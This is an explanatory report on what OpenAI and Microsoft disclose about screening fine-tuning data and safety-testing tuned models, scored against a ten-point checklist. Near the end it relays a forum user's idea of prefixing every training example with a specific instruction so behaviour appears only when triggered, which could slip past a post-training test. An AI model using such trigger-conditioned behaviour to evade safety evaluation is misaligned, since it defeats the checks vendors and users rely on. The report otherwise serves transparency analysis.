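# What closed-model vendors publish about safety checks on fine-tuning data

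## How hosted fine-tuning works and where a vendor can check it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it is given. A closed model is one whose vendor keeps the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and sells access only through an online interface. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a house format, a tone or one narrow task. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download, but customers of a closed model must rely on the vendor to run the training. OpenAI and Google have offered this for their own models, Microsoft for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

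In this report, hosted fine-tuning means further training a vendor's model on a customer's examples, on servers run by the vendor or a cloud partner, without giving the customer the weights. Researchers often call it fine-tuning as a service. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) holds the provider responsible for safety in this arrangement, since the provider trains the model, hosts it and delivers every answer.

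OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the process, though OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. The customer first writes a training file of example conversations, one per line, each with a prompt and the answer the customer wants. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with fifty. The customer uploads the file and creates a job, naming the base model, the file and a training method. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples, adjusting its weights so that its answers come closer to those in the file. When the job ends, the customer gets an identifier for the tuned model and sends it prompts through the same interface that serves the base model. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, a trade-press report, OpenAI owns the tuned model but only the customer who supplied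 the data can use it.

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide describes other methods, including one in which the customer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and another in which the customer defines a grader that scores the model's own attempts. What a vendor can check therefore depends on the method.

Besides enforcing their usage rules, vendors have a reason to check because tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, sometimes without any bad intent. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect after training on harmless data, and *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that customers may include harmful material on purpose or by accident.

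### Three points at which a vendor can check

Upload screening is an automated check of the training file before training starts. The program can check every example, including a single odd line among thousands that later tests would miss. Rejecting a file at this stage also saves the cost of training. But the vendor cannot yet observe how the examples will affect the model, because the tuned model does not exist. Hu and colleagues stress that material which looks harmless to a content filter can still make a model less safe.

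In the tuned-model test, the vendor's software sends the finished model a set of prompts and scores the answers for safety before the customer may use the model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a simulated conversation with the tuned model, which software then rates for harmful responses. Such a test can detect a change in behaviour whatever caused it, but it covers only the prompts the vendor included, and a bad score does not identify the lines of training data responsible. The data check and the tuned-model test can give different results. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a customer reports that the data files were not flagged before training but the job still failed at the end.

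Abuse monitoring means checking prompts and answers while a model is in use. Only at this stage can the vendor see the requests people actually make and track them over time. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes software that weighs how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and answers, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks intentional. Another model, or sometimes an employee, does a further review. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. OpenAI argues for this kind of check in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), because it says some serious risks become visible only across multiple interactions.

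Monitoring starts only once the customer has the model. Some customers can also reduce it. Microsoft does no human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring, and it acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. Microsoft's data-handling page describes base and fine-tuned models together, which suggests that the same monitoring covers both, though Microsoft doesn't state this outright.

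Vendors' own pages can blur these terms. OpenAI's guide to data controls lists file uploads and fine-tuning jobs in a table of abuse-monitoring logs, with the usual retention of 30 days. So OpenAI keeps logs of activity there, but readers can't tell from the table whether a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) reads the training file.

### The ten-point checklist

Each vendor describes its checks in its own words, so a comparison needs a fixed set of questions. The ten-point checklist in the table is this reference's own and has no official standing. One precedent is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI developers on 100 disclosure items, including risk thresholds, evidence that safety measures work, a change log and the process for enforcing usage rules. No item title in that index mentions fine-tuning by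 customers, which is one reason for a separate list.

The last column applies the checklist to an invented vendor sentence: "We screen uploads for harmful content."

| Point | What a full statement gives | What the invented sentence settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stage | Upload screening, tuned-model test or abuse monitoring | Uploads, so probably before training |
| 2. Checker | A classifier, a language model, a word list or a person | Nothing |
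| 3. Harm categories | A named list, with definitions | "Harmful", undefined |
| 4. Threshold | The score, severity or share of failures above which the vendor rejects | Nothing |
| 5. Unit and tolerance | Whether the vendor judges the line, the file or the model, and how many failures it accepts | Nothing |
| 6. Consequence | Dropped lines, a failed job, a blocked model, a suspended account | Nothing |
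| 7. Notice | What the customer learns: categories, line numbers, scores | Nothing |
| 8. Appeal or exemption | A route to a second look, or approval for special uses | Nothing |
| 9. Error rates | How often the check rejects acceptable material (false positives) and lets harmful material through (false negatives) | Nothing |
| 10. Date and version | When the vendor wrote the statement and which models it covers | Nothing |

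Even the first row is a generous reading, since "uploads" could also mean documents that customers attach to ordinary questions. A vendor could publish the sentence in good faith whether it matches files against a list of banned words and silently drops the matching lines, or has a language model grade every line and cancels the whole job after one bad grade. Both consequences are realistic. Microsoft fails the entire job when it detects harmful content above a set severity. *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (Veeragoni, 2025), a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, quotes a fine-tuning policy that instead drops images with people, faces or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) from the dataset.

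Points 4, 5 and 9 belong together, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Let a screening program wrongly flag each harmless line with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let a file hold $n$ harmless lines. If one flagged line is enough for the vendor to reject the file, the chance of a wrongful rejection is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand and a single flag fails a file, a file of 50 lines fails about 5% of the time, and a file of 10,000 lines almost always fails. If the vendor instead tolerates flags on up to 1% of lines, the large file almost never fails, because it gets about ten wrong flags and is allowed a hundred. Real errors would probably cluster, since lines in the same file tend to resemble each other, so the formula is only a rough guide. Customers need both $p$ and the vendor's tolerance to estimate even roughly whether a file will pass.

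Vendors have a defensible reason to withhold some of this information. An exact threshold helps someone with bad intentions estimate how much will get past the check. That reason is weaker for broad harm categories and for how to appeal, and it barely applies to the date. An overall false-positive rate would also seem to reveal little. A low mark on the checklist therefore means that a statement lacks detail, and the vendor may have had good reasons for some of the gaps.

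### Reading silence in a document

A vendor may run a safety check without mentioning it in a particular document. For example, under the heading "Safety checks" in its guide to supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI describes its test of the finished model but doesn't mention screening the training file. Yet in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes an error message in which the company attributes a failed job to an "unsafe training file" that its moderation system had blocked.

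Omissions are stronger evidence when the writer meant to be complete and would have known the missing fact. If a vendor lists the harm categories that a check covers, a category missing from the list probably falls outside that check, though another check may cover it. How-to guides aren't meant to be complete in this way. Developers read them for working instructions, and few would expect to find a false-negative rate there, so its absence is poor evidence that the vendor never measured it.

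Deleted statements call for the same caution. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. That omission doesn't show that the company stopped using energy. Similarly, a vendor that removes a sentence about a safety check may have ended the check or may only have shortened the page.

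A reader can verify the statement "Microsoft does not give the threshold on this page", but "Microsoft has no threshold" would be false, because Microsoft states on the same page that it uses predefined thresholds that customers cannot change. A vendor's description of a check is evidence of what the vendor claims to do, but it does not show how well the check works.

### How much each kind of evidence can carry

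Documentation is the best evidence of what a vendor claims to do, followed by error messages, launch posts and customer forum posts. But a genuine error message is the best evidence of whether a check exists at all.

Vendors maintain documentation for customers who rely on it, and it is the most likely place to find which categories of content a vendor checks for and what happens when data fails a check. But vendors rewrite these pages in place, and not always with a date. OpenAI marks its enterprise privacy page "Updated: January 8, 2026", while its fine-tuning guide is undated. Showing that a vendor changed its wording therefore requires two saved copies with known dates.

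Error messages also come from the vendor, and the check itself triggers them, so they show that it ran. They can include details that the documentation leaves out. Microsoft's published sample of a rejection names only the types of harm. A question on Microsoft's support site, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025; "RAI" stands for "responsible AI"), quotes a real rejection that also gives a count, 70 under violence, and a heading for the line numbers. But outsiders mostly see these messages when customers paste them, and a customer may cut or misread one.

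A launch post has a firm date, so it helps establish when a vendor first claimed something. It describes plans and selling points, often in general terms. For example, a Microsoft post announcing Azure models open to fine-tuning mentions "safety systems built in", which doesn't settle any of the ten points. Launch posts also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a new form of automated safety processing as a preview being tested with early customers. OpenAI's undated data guide describes the same feature as an option with conditions, and the guide is the better source for current practice.

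Messages that customers quote in forum posts are fairly good evidence, especially when strangers quote the same words. An academic classifying political debate, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, and another customer, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, both quote the message about too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies. The second version has "invalid" where the first has "unsafe", so OpenAI may have revised the wording at some point. Customers' claims about their own data deserve less trust. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, the customer insists that the material contained no harassment and that the block was a false positive. That may well be right, but no outsider can look at the file.

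Staff replies can also be guesses. Veeragoni, whom Microsoft's site labels an external staff moderator, explained a rejected image by writing that OpenAI had "likely" updated its rules, and the site marks this as the accepted answer. Complaints also can't establish an error rate, because that would require the number of accepted files, and customers whose files pass have little reason to post.

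## Screening of uploaded training files at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's August 2023 announcement of fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its chat models, describes in one sentence how the company screens customers' training data. OpenAI runs the data through its Moderation API and a "GPT-4 powered moderation system" to detect material that conflicts with its safety standards.

The Moderation API is a classifier that developers can call themselves. For each text, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each harm category, which OpenAI defines in an information sheet for developers. The announcement gives no such detail about the GPT-4 system. Presumably OpenAI gives GPT-4 the examples along with written rules and asks for a verdict. The two would complement each other, since a classifier is fast and inexpensive to run, while a large language model can follow a conversation over several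 turns and apply rules that no classifier category covers.

In this sentence, OpenAI doesn't define "unsafe" or explain whether the two systems read the customer's prompts, the desired answers or both. It also doesn't say which verdict counts if the systems disagree, or what happens after they detect unsafe content, which could be anything from dropping a line to closing the account. OpenAI's stated aim is to preserve the default model's safety features, but screening for unsafe content achieves this only in part, because harmless-looking examples can also weaken a model's refusals.

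The statement may also be out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, its older text-moderation models shut down on 27 October 2025 in favour of the newer omni-moderation family, and customers lose access to GPT-4 on 23 October 2026. OpenAI may well have moved its screening to newer, possibly stricter models, but none of the guides described below names the models now used for screening.

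### Where OpenAI's guides mention screening

OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, the default method, doesn't describe a screening step for training files in its June 2026 version. The guide's "Safety checks" section covers only the test of the finished model, in 13 categories. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a separate guide to the company's checks in general, links to that section for fine-tuning. In the technical reference, *Create fine-tuning job*, the entry for the training file covers its format and the label it needs at upload, but not its content.

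OpenAI describes screening in its guides to two specialised fine-tuning methods. One guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, covers tuning with a customer-defined grader. In it, OpenAI writes that the training set must first pass an automated screening process "for product safety reasons". Screening begins when the customer starts a job with the file, not when they upload it, and takes longer for large files (the limit is 50,000 examples). OpenAI also screens the test set, a smaller file for measuring progress. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without delay.

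In this passage, OpenAI explains the timing well but not what the program looks for or what happens to a file that fails. OpenAI bills reinforcement fine-tuning jobs only for time in the core training loop, not for validating datasets or running safety tests. A customer whose job fails at screening should therefore owe nothing, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

The other guide, OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, covers training on images and is much more specific. OpenAI scans the images before training and excludes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. Veeragoni, the Microsoft moderator, quoted these rules to an Azure customer. The guide also lists the reasons a customer may see for a skipped image, which include the four exclusions and technical faults such as a dead link, an oversized file or a wrong format.

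A customer noticed in the forum thread *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* that none of the four exclusions matches a category in the Moderation API. OpenAI must therefore use at least one other program to screen images. Most of the exclusions also have little to do with harmful content in the usual sense. A photograph of a face is harmless, but a model trained on many of them might learn to identify people.

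OpenAI's documentation does mention screening, but a developer who reads only the guide to the default method could first learn of it when a job fails.

It is less certain that the details in the reinforcement guide also hold for supervised jobs. The upload process is the same for both, and the refusals that customers report in supervised jobs fit the guide's description, but the promise of reuse fits less well. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, from July 2025, a customer writes that OpenAI was blocking nearly all of their jobs, although all the data had passed in earlier jobs. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complains that OpenAI blocked a data set a month after it was prepared. Both reports could fit the guide if the customers uploaded the same data as a new file or chose a different base model, or if OpenAI changed the check in between.

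### What OpenAI tells a customer whose file fails

The standard refusal for a text file states that the file either has too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI counts bad examples and tolerates some. The second ground seems to concern what a model would learn from the file as a whole. A thousand polite conversations that together teach a model to leave out safety warnings might fail on that ground even though no single example breaks a rule. The message doesn't specify which ground applied, how many examples were too many, or which harm category was involved.

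OpenAI seems to have given customers more detail in the past. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, an undated thread from when GPT-3.5 was the usual model to tune, a healthcare customer describes OpenAI flagging particular lines, apparently for personal names and pasted search results. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread about the later GPT-4o mini, customers complain that OpenAI no longer tells them which lines violated a category. One asks how anyone could find a single flagged political comment in a dataset of 1,000.

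OpenAI drops individual image examples from training files, but it can also refuse the whole file. In *Vision Finetuning failure* (October 2024), a customer training on Pokémon cartoons quoted a message that the job had failed because too many images "were skipped due to moderation". The image guide doesn't mention such a limit. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning* (February 2025), another customer had 1,730 image examples skipped in a file of 9,443. The listed reasons included children, faces and people, but also inaccessible links and invalid formats. The customer was nearly certain that most of the pictures showed plants. Because the message listed the reasons together, faulty links could explain the skipped examples as easily as a mistaken face detector.

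In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 complains that OpenAI kept rejecting pictures of industrial settings. The person who answers appears to work for OpenAI, since they look up the customer's job, find the file and mention changes they are making to the code. They explain that OpenAI had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was making them more specific. OpenAI would tell customers why it skipped examples, but would not identify each one unless an outright violation had blocked the whole file.

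In the same exchange, wguo6358 put the share of wrongly flagged images at almost 80%. The apparent employee then listed twelve positions in the file to inspect, and the customer concluded that those pictures accidentally included human faces. At least some of these "false positives" were therefore correct applications of a published rule. The apparent employee accepted that the system makes mistakes, and in a later reply in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* wished for "better precision" in telling harmful datasets from harmless ones.

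Customers may be able to get an exemption, at least for images. The same replies mention "trust tiers", under which OpenAI reviews the use cases of large and small partners, and stress that customers can't get an exception by paying more. None of the guides discussed above mentions such a tier for training data. Customers with text files describe having no recourse. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer building a therapy assistant reports that ChatGPT answered the training prompts well one at a time, but OpenAI refused the file containing them. The academic in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* asked OpenAI to whitelist a dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later.

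### Files that passed the Moderation API and still failed

OpenAI Support sent that academic a list of steps, including pre-checking the data with the Moderation API. Many customers have tried this, and their reports largely agree that it doesn't solve the problem.

The 2024 reports mostly concern GPT-4o mini. The Moderation API flagged 17 of one customer's 900 examples, and the customer removed them but got the same refusal. This post appears almost word for word in both the academic's thread and *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, so the two threads aren't fully independent evidence. Another customer in the second thread removed every example with even one flagged category, which left 6% of the data, and OpenAI still refused the file. The same step worked for a third customer. Some customers report the opposite, including one who successfully trained on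 examples that the Moderation API had flagged.

In August 2025, a customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked whether the fine-tuning check was stricter than the public tool and whether it had a hidden cumulative threshold. The customer wrote in one place that the tool flagged no examples and in another that it flagged hardly any. By October, a customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked a dataset at a very low cut-off score of 0.001 and got no flags. OpenAI accepted that dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused it for the GPT-4.1 models and all the GPT-4o models the customer tried. The academic and another customer in the earlier thread had also trained on GPT-3.5 without trouble before OpenAI refused their data for GPT-4o mini.

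In 2023, OpenAI said it screens training files with two systems, the Moderation API and a GPT-4 system that customers can't run themselves. This is the simplest explanation for why a file can pass the Moderation API and still be rejected. In the undated thread *Is there a "moderation" endpoint for fine-tuning data?*, another forum user says that no public tool matches the fine-tuning check. If that is right, the advice from OpenAI Support covers only one of the two systems.

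Other factors may also contribute. OpenAI may apply stricter limits to more capable models, which would explain the GPT-3.5 results. It may also judge the file as a whole, as the second reason in its message suggests. In their own tests, some customers check each message separately and others join a whole conversation into one text, which can change the classifier's score.

Chance may also affect whether a file passes. The customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs at the same time on the same data, except that the instruction messages were labeled "system" in one and "developer" in the other. One job finished and the other failed. The label might affect the check, but a language model used as a grader can also give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader flags each of 1,000 lines with probability 1%, independently on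 each run, and that OpenAI rejects a file with more than ten flags. The file would then fail about 42% of the time, and two runs on identical data would disagree nearly half the time. A file whose expected number of flags was far from the limit would get the same result almost every time.

If the customers ran the public tool correctly, these reports show that the mismatch occurs, but not how often. Outsiders can inspect the data in at least one case. After a second message from OpenAI Support, the academic tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of Twitter posts that researchers use to test whether software can detect a writer's stance, and OpenAI refused that too. The academic says that it contains political statements and some offensive language, so a refusal is understandable under a strict reading of the rules. But the purpose was to label such posts rather than write them.

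### Microsoft's data evaluation

Microsoft describes its own check, called data evaluation, for the OpenAI models that customers fine-tune on Azure. A version of its safety-evaluation page online in November 2025 covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft may have revised the page since, because that version still presents these as the most advanced models customers can fine-tune.

Microsoft's page says that software automatically evaluates a customer's training data during the job that imports it, before training starts. The software checks for four types of harm (violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm), and the page links to a definition of each. If it detects harmful content "above the specified severity level", the job fails, and the customer receives a message that lists the categories detected and asks them to fix the data and try again. Microsoft's sample message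 lists hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence. The customer isn't charged for a job that fails this way. The evaluation runs in a private workspace for that customer, in the same geography as their Azure resource, and Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of it.

Microsoft's page doesn't specify the severity level it uses for training data. The scale is presumably the one from Microsoft's content filters, which check prompts and answers in a deployed model, because Microsoft describes the fine-tuning checks as grounded in Azure's content filtering. Microsoft applies default filters to nearly all its Azure OpenAI models and refers readers to a list of categories and severity levels. But the level for training data can't be inferred from the default for deployed models, because Microsoft sets the fine-tuning thresholds separately. A customer's own filter settings don't affect those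 thresholds.

Microsoft's page also doesn't make clear how many lines above the level a file may contain. Read literally, it means a single such line is enough to fail a job, whereas OpenAI's "too many examples" implies that some are allowed. If Microsoft allows none, large files are much more likely to fail than small ones, as the calculation in the first section showed.

In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, posted on 14 October, Cohen (2024) quoted a refusal for violence that had a heading for the harmful lines but no line numbers. Cohen complained that Azure's interface didn't identify the rows. The refusal that Ayala posted in February 2025, described earlier, was more detailed. Microsoft may have improved the message in those four months, but two posts are weak evidence of a trend. Ayala's message also concerned the validation file, so Microsoft screens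 the held-out examples used to measure progress during training as well as the examples that the model learns from.

Cohen had already filtered the data with OpenAI's Moderation API, and asked whether Microsoft knew of the "misalignment" between the two companies. The mismatch is less surprising at Microsoft than at OpenAI, because Microsoft never claims to use that tool for its data evaluation. Cohen also removed only the conversations that the tool flagged, so milder violence would have stayed in the file. This could matter because some of the data came from films and television programmes.

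In Ayala's case, the organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, and it needed the violent examples to train a classifier, but Microsoft refused the data. A careful reader of Microsoft's page would have expected this, since the page rules out any link between custom filters and the fine-tuning thresholds. However, a customer with an approved exemption could easily assume that it covered training too.

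Training data for classifiers is hard for both vendors to screen. To teach a model to recognise threats, a customer has to include threats in the prompts, while the desired answer may be a single harmless word such as "violent". Such a file would pass a check of the answers alone but might fail one that covers the prompts. Neither company explains which parts of an example it screens. The refusals of Ayala's data and the academic's political posts suggest that both companies screen the prompts, but without the files this is a guess.

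### Both vendors against the ten points

The table separates what each vendor documents from what appears only in refusal messages or forum posts.

| Point | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stage | Documented for reinforcement jobs: after the job starts, before training. Images: before training | Documented: during data import, before training |
| 2. Checker | Moderation API and a GPT-4 system, as of August 2023 | "Automatically"; program not named |
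| 3. Harm categories | Text: none listed for training files. Images: people, faces, children, CAPTCHAs | Four, with linked definitions |
| 4. Threshold | Not given | Fixed severity level, value not given |
| 5. Unit and tolerance | "Too many examples", in refusal messages only; number not given | Not given; one customer's message counts 70 items |
| 6. Consequence | Text: failed job, in messages only. Images: dropped, as documented; too many fail the job, in messages only | Documented: failed job, no charge |
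| 7. Notice | Text: a general message without categories or lines. Images: a list of reasons | Documented: categories. In messages: a count and a heading for line numbers |
| 8. Appeal or exemption | None in the guides; a forum reply mentions trust tiers for images | Customers can't change thresholds; no appeal described |
| 9. Error rates | Not given | Not given |
| 10. Date and version | The 2023 statement is dated and concerns GPT-3.5 Turbo; the guides are undated but name models | Undated page, marked as a preview; names three models |

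Microsoft's documentation is better on the points that matter most to a customer whose file has just failed, such as the categories checked and what the customer is charged. Only OpenAI names the programs it uses for checking, but for text files that information comes from a three-year-old launch post. OpenAI has little reason to expand it now, because since July 2026 only organisations that have recently used a tuned model can start new fine-tuning jobs, and from 6 January 2027 OpenAI will accept no new jobs.

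## Safety tests of the finished model at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft each run an automated safety test on the new model after training. A model can fail even if its training file passed screening, and the customer then can't deploy it. OpenAI publishes much more about this test, including a list of harm categories, than about its screening of text files.

### From training to verdict at OpenAI

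In the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini posted the job's log. Training ran for about 47 minutes. Then, within one second, OpenAI's software saved two copies of the model, reported that a new fine-tuned model existed and began "Evaluating model against our usage policies". The model is therefore complete when the test starts.

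OpenAI writes in its guide to supervised fine-tuning that it assesses the finished model's behaviour in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment.

OpenAI gives this description in its guide to the default method, but writes in its general guide to safety checks that it checks all fine-tuned models. Its billing rules for reinforcement fine-tuning also mention safety tests. Customers who use the specialised methods should expect a test too, though perhaps not the same one.

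It is less clear which copy of the model OpenAI tests. At the end of each pass through the training data, the software saves a checkpoint, a full working copy of the model. Customers can use the last three, and OpenAI recommends an earlier one if later passes have made the model memorise its examples. The log above has two checkpoints but one evaluation step, and in its guide OpenAI refers only to "the resulting model". Later passes usually move a model further from its original behaviour, so the last checkpoint would often be the least likely to pass the test. OpenAI may well test every checkpoint without saying so.

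### The 13 categories

The table gives OpenAI's categories with shortened definitions. The last column marks those that also exist in the public Moderation API.

| Category | Definition | In the Moderation API |
|---|---|---|
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Yes |
| hate | Hate based on race, religion, disability or another protected trait | Yes |
| hate/threatening | Such hate with violence or serious harm towards the group | Yes |
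| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | Yes |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Yes |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 | Yes |
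| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Yes |
| advice | Advice or guidance "that violates our policies" | No |
| highly-sensitive | Highly sensitive data "that violates our policies" | No |
| propaganda | Praise or assistance for ideology "that violates our policies" | No |
| sensitive | Sensitive data "that violates our policies" | No |

The public tool also has 13 categories, according to both OpenAI's guide to the tool and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Nine match the test's categories, with nearly identical definitions. The other four don't appear in the test: harassment, illicit/violent, self-harm and violence/graphic.

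The test omits illicit/violent and violence/graphic, but this hardly matters because its illicit and violence categories cover both. The other two omissions leave gaps. The nine shared categories don't cover insults that neither threaten anyone nor attack a protected group, or stories that depict self-harm without encouraging it. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have decided that customers can have good uses for such output, for instance in fiction or comedy.

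The four categories that exist only in the test are hard to interpret because OpenAI defines each of them by pointing to its policies without linking to a passage. "Advice" might mean medical, legal or financial advice, and "sensitive" data might mean health records or identity numbers. The definitions don't distinguish sensitive from highly sensitive data. The propaganda definition is slightly more specific, since it mentions praise or assistance for an ideology. A clinic or law firm that wants a model to give advice and handle personal data can't tell from these definitions what would make its model fail.

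At least one of the shared categories is hard to apply to a model's answers. OpenAI defines self-harm/intent as content in which "the speaker" expresses an intention to self-harm, which makes sense for a classifier that reads messages from people. Applied literally to a model's answers, it would catch only those in which the model says it is about to hurt itself. More plausibly, the category describes the test prompt, in which a simulated user expresses the intention, and OpenAI grades the model's response. If so, the 13 names may sort the prompts, and customers can't tell from the definitions what counts as a passing answer. This would matter most for violence, since ordinary language models write murder mysteries and OpenAI presumably doesn't fail every answer in which somebody dies.

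### How many failures are too many

OpenAI doesn't publish how many examples it evaluates in each category or how many failures it tolerates, so a customer can't tell what "too many" means. It also doesn't publish the test prompts, identify the program or person that grades the answers, or say how many models pass. It doesn't say whether the thresholds differ between categories, although it would be reasonable to tolerate a few failures on violence and none on sexual content involving minors.

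The number of prompts matters more than it might seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI accepts failures on up to 5% of the prompts in a category, and that a certain model would fail 4% of such prompts in the long run. On these rules the model deserves to pass. But if the test has only 50 prompts in that category, three failures are enough for a block, and this model would have at least three about 32% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, OpenAI would block it about 5% of the time. (Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes independence.)

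If a customer's model narrowly fails a short test, training again on the same data might work as well as rewriting the data. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reports that the same data set first produced a passing model and later a failing one. Without knowing the size of the test, outsiders can't tell whether chance could explain this.

### What the customer learns after a failure

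When a model fails, OpenAI sends a message in the fine-tuning job that names the categories below the required threshold. The customer can view the results in the job's "moderation checks" section. A program can also fetch them by requesting the job's events, a log of what has happened to it, and looking for those of type `moderation_checks`. OpenAI says these events include details on category results and enforcement. Customers get much less detail when OpenAI refuses a text file, since the standard refusal names no category. OpenAI doesn't mention showing the prompts the model failed or its answers.

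OpenAI's technical reference gives little help to developers who want to automate this step. *Graders*, a reference page that also covers fine-tuning jobs, allows only two event types, "message" and "metrics", and does not specify the format of the attached data. Its description of a job lists no field for safety results. Its example of a finished job has no such field either, though that job ran in May 2025 and the example may be out of date. The guide is probably right and the reference incomplete, because OpenAI had a reason to add the event type to the guide and could easily have forgotten to update the reference.

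OpenAI suggests that customers fix a failing model by retraining it with additional data, and links to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The link leads to the version of 8 May 2024, which is older than the GPT-4.1 models from April 2025 that customers can tune with this method. Customers can't tell from the link whether OpenAI still grades against the 2024 rules or just left an old link in place.

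In the February thread, another forum user says the obvious remedy is to add examples in which the model refuses dangerous requests. The user calls this a "dumb dilemma" because the examples must contain those requests, which can lead OpenAI's screening to reject the whole training file. OpenAI warns of a related problem in its Moderation API guide, where it says a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. It doesn't mention an exemption for refusal examples in training files.

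The same user also suggests starting every training example with a very specific instruction, so that the new behaviour appears only when that instruction is present. The user is guessing that OpenAI tests the model without the customer's instructions. If the guess is right, the test would miss harmful behaviour that depends on the instruction, just as it would miss harmless behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say what instructions, if any, the model receives during the test.

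### The evaluation called `refusals_v3`

The name `refusals_v3` appears in customers' error messages. In the February 2026 log, OpenAI's software reported an internal error in the "moderation eval refusals_v3", tried the eval three times, and then marked the job as failed. Other customers with GPT-4.1 models described the same failure on unrelated data that they considered harmless. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer also reports it on GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini.

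OpenAI doesn't explain the name `refusals_v3` in its supervised fine-tuning guide, its general guide to safety checks or its technical reference. In the undated thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a customer tuning GPT-4o mini quotes an error message in which the software failed "for category hate", and another customer mentions illicit and sexual. All three categories are in the guide's list of 13, so `refusals_v3` is very likely the published test or a part of it. The word "refusals" suggests that OpenAI sends prompts the model should refuse and counts how often it doesn't. The "v3" suggests at least two earlier versions, which these documents don't mention.

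A test of refusals would fit the known risk that tuning weakens them. It would also explain why a customer's use case may have so little to do with whether the model passes. One customer in the same thread was tuning on data unrelated to the categories, but a refusal test would include prompts about hate and violence even for a model tuned on recipes or invoices. It would be weaker at catching a model that gives bad answers to innocent questions, because it would include only prompts that a model should refuse.

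When the test broke down in the February case, OpenAI's software let the job fail instead of releasing the model untested. That is the cautious choice, but it left customers with acceptable models without a working result. The customer who saw the error again in May asked whether the finished model was usable anyway and what to do when the test fails. A topic list on OpenAI's forum dates that thread to 12 May 2026 and shows no replies. In the older thread on safety evaluation errors, someone relayed that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. A customer then asked for a release note, but that person had nothing more to share.

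### Microsoft's model evaluation

Microsoft also tests models after training and before the customer can deploy them. It describes the test as a simulated conversation with the tuned model, using the same approach it applies to base models. Software then checks for harmful content in the same four categories it uses for the training data.

If a model produces harmful content at above "an acceptable rate", Microsoft tells the customer that the model isn't available for deployment and names the categories of harm. In the sample message, the model scores above acceptable thresholds for violence and self-harm, and Microsoft asks the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run if the model fails. It doesn't publish the acceptable rate, the number or length of the test conversations, or how severe an answer must be to count as harmful.

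As in the data evaluation, Microsoft applies fixed thresholds regardless of how a customer has configured the run-time filters. Those filters block content at medium severity in all four categories by default, but customers can adjust them. A legitimate customer, such as a publisher of crime fiction, could therefore relax the violence filter on an ordinary model and still be unable to deploy a tuned model that writes equally violent scenes.

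Microsoft's description is most precise about its privacy commitments. The commitments it makes for the data evaluation also apply to the test of the finished model, and Microsoft adds that it keeps only the final assessment, "deployable or not deployable". Read literally, this means that Microsoft discards the simulated conversation and the scores.

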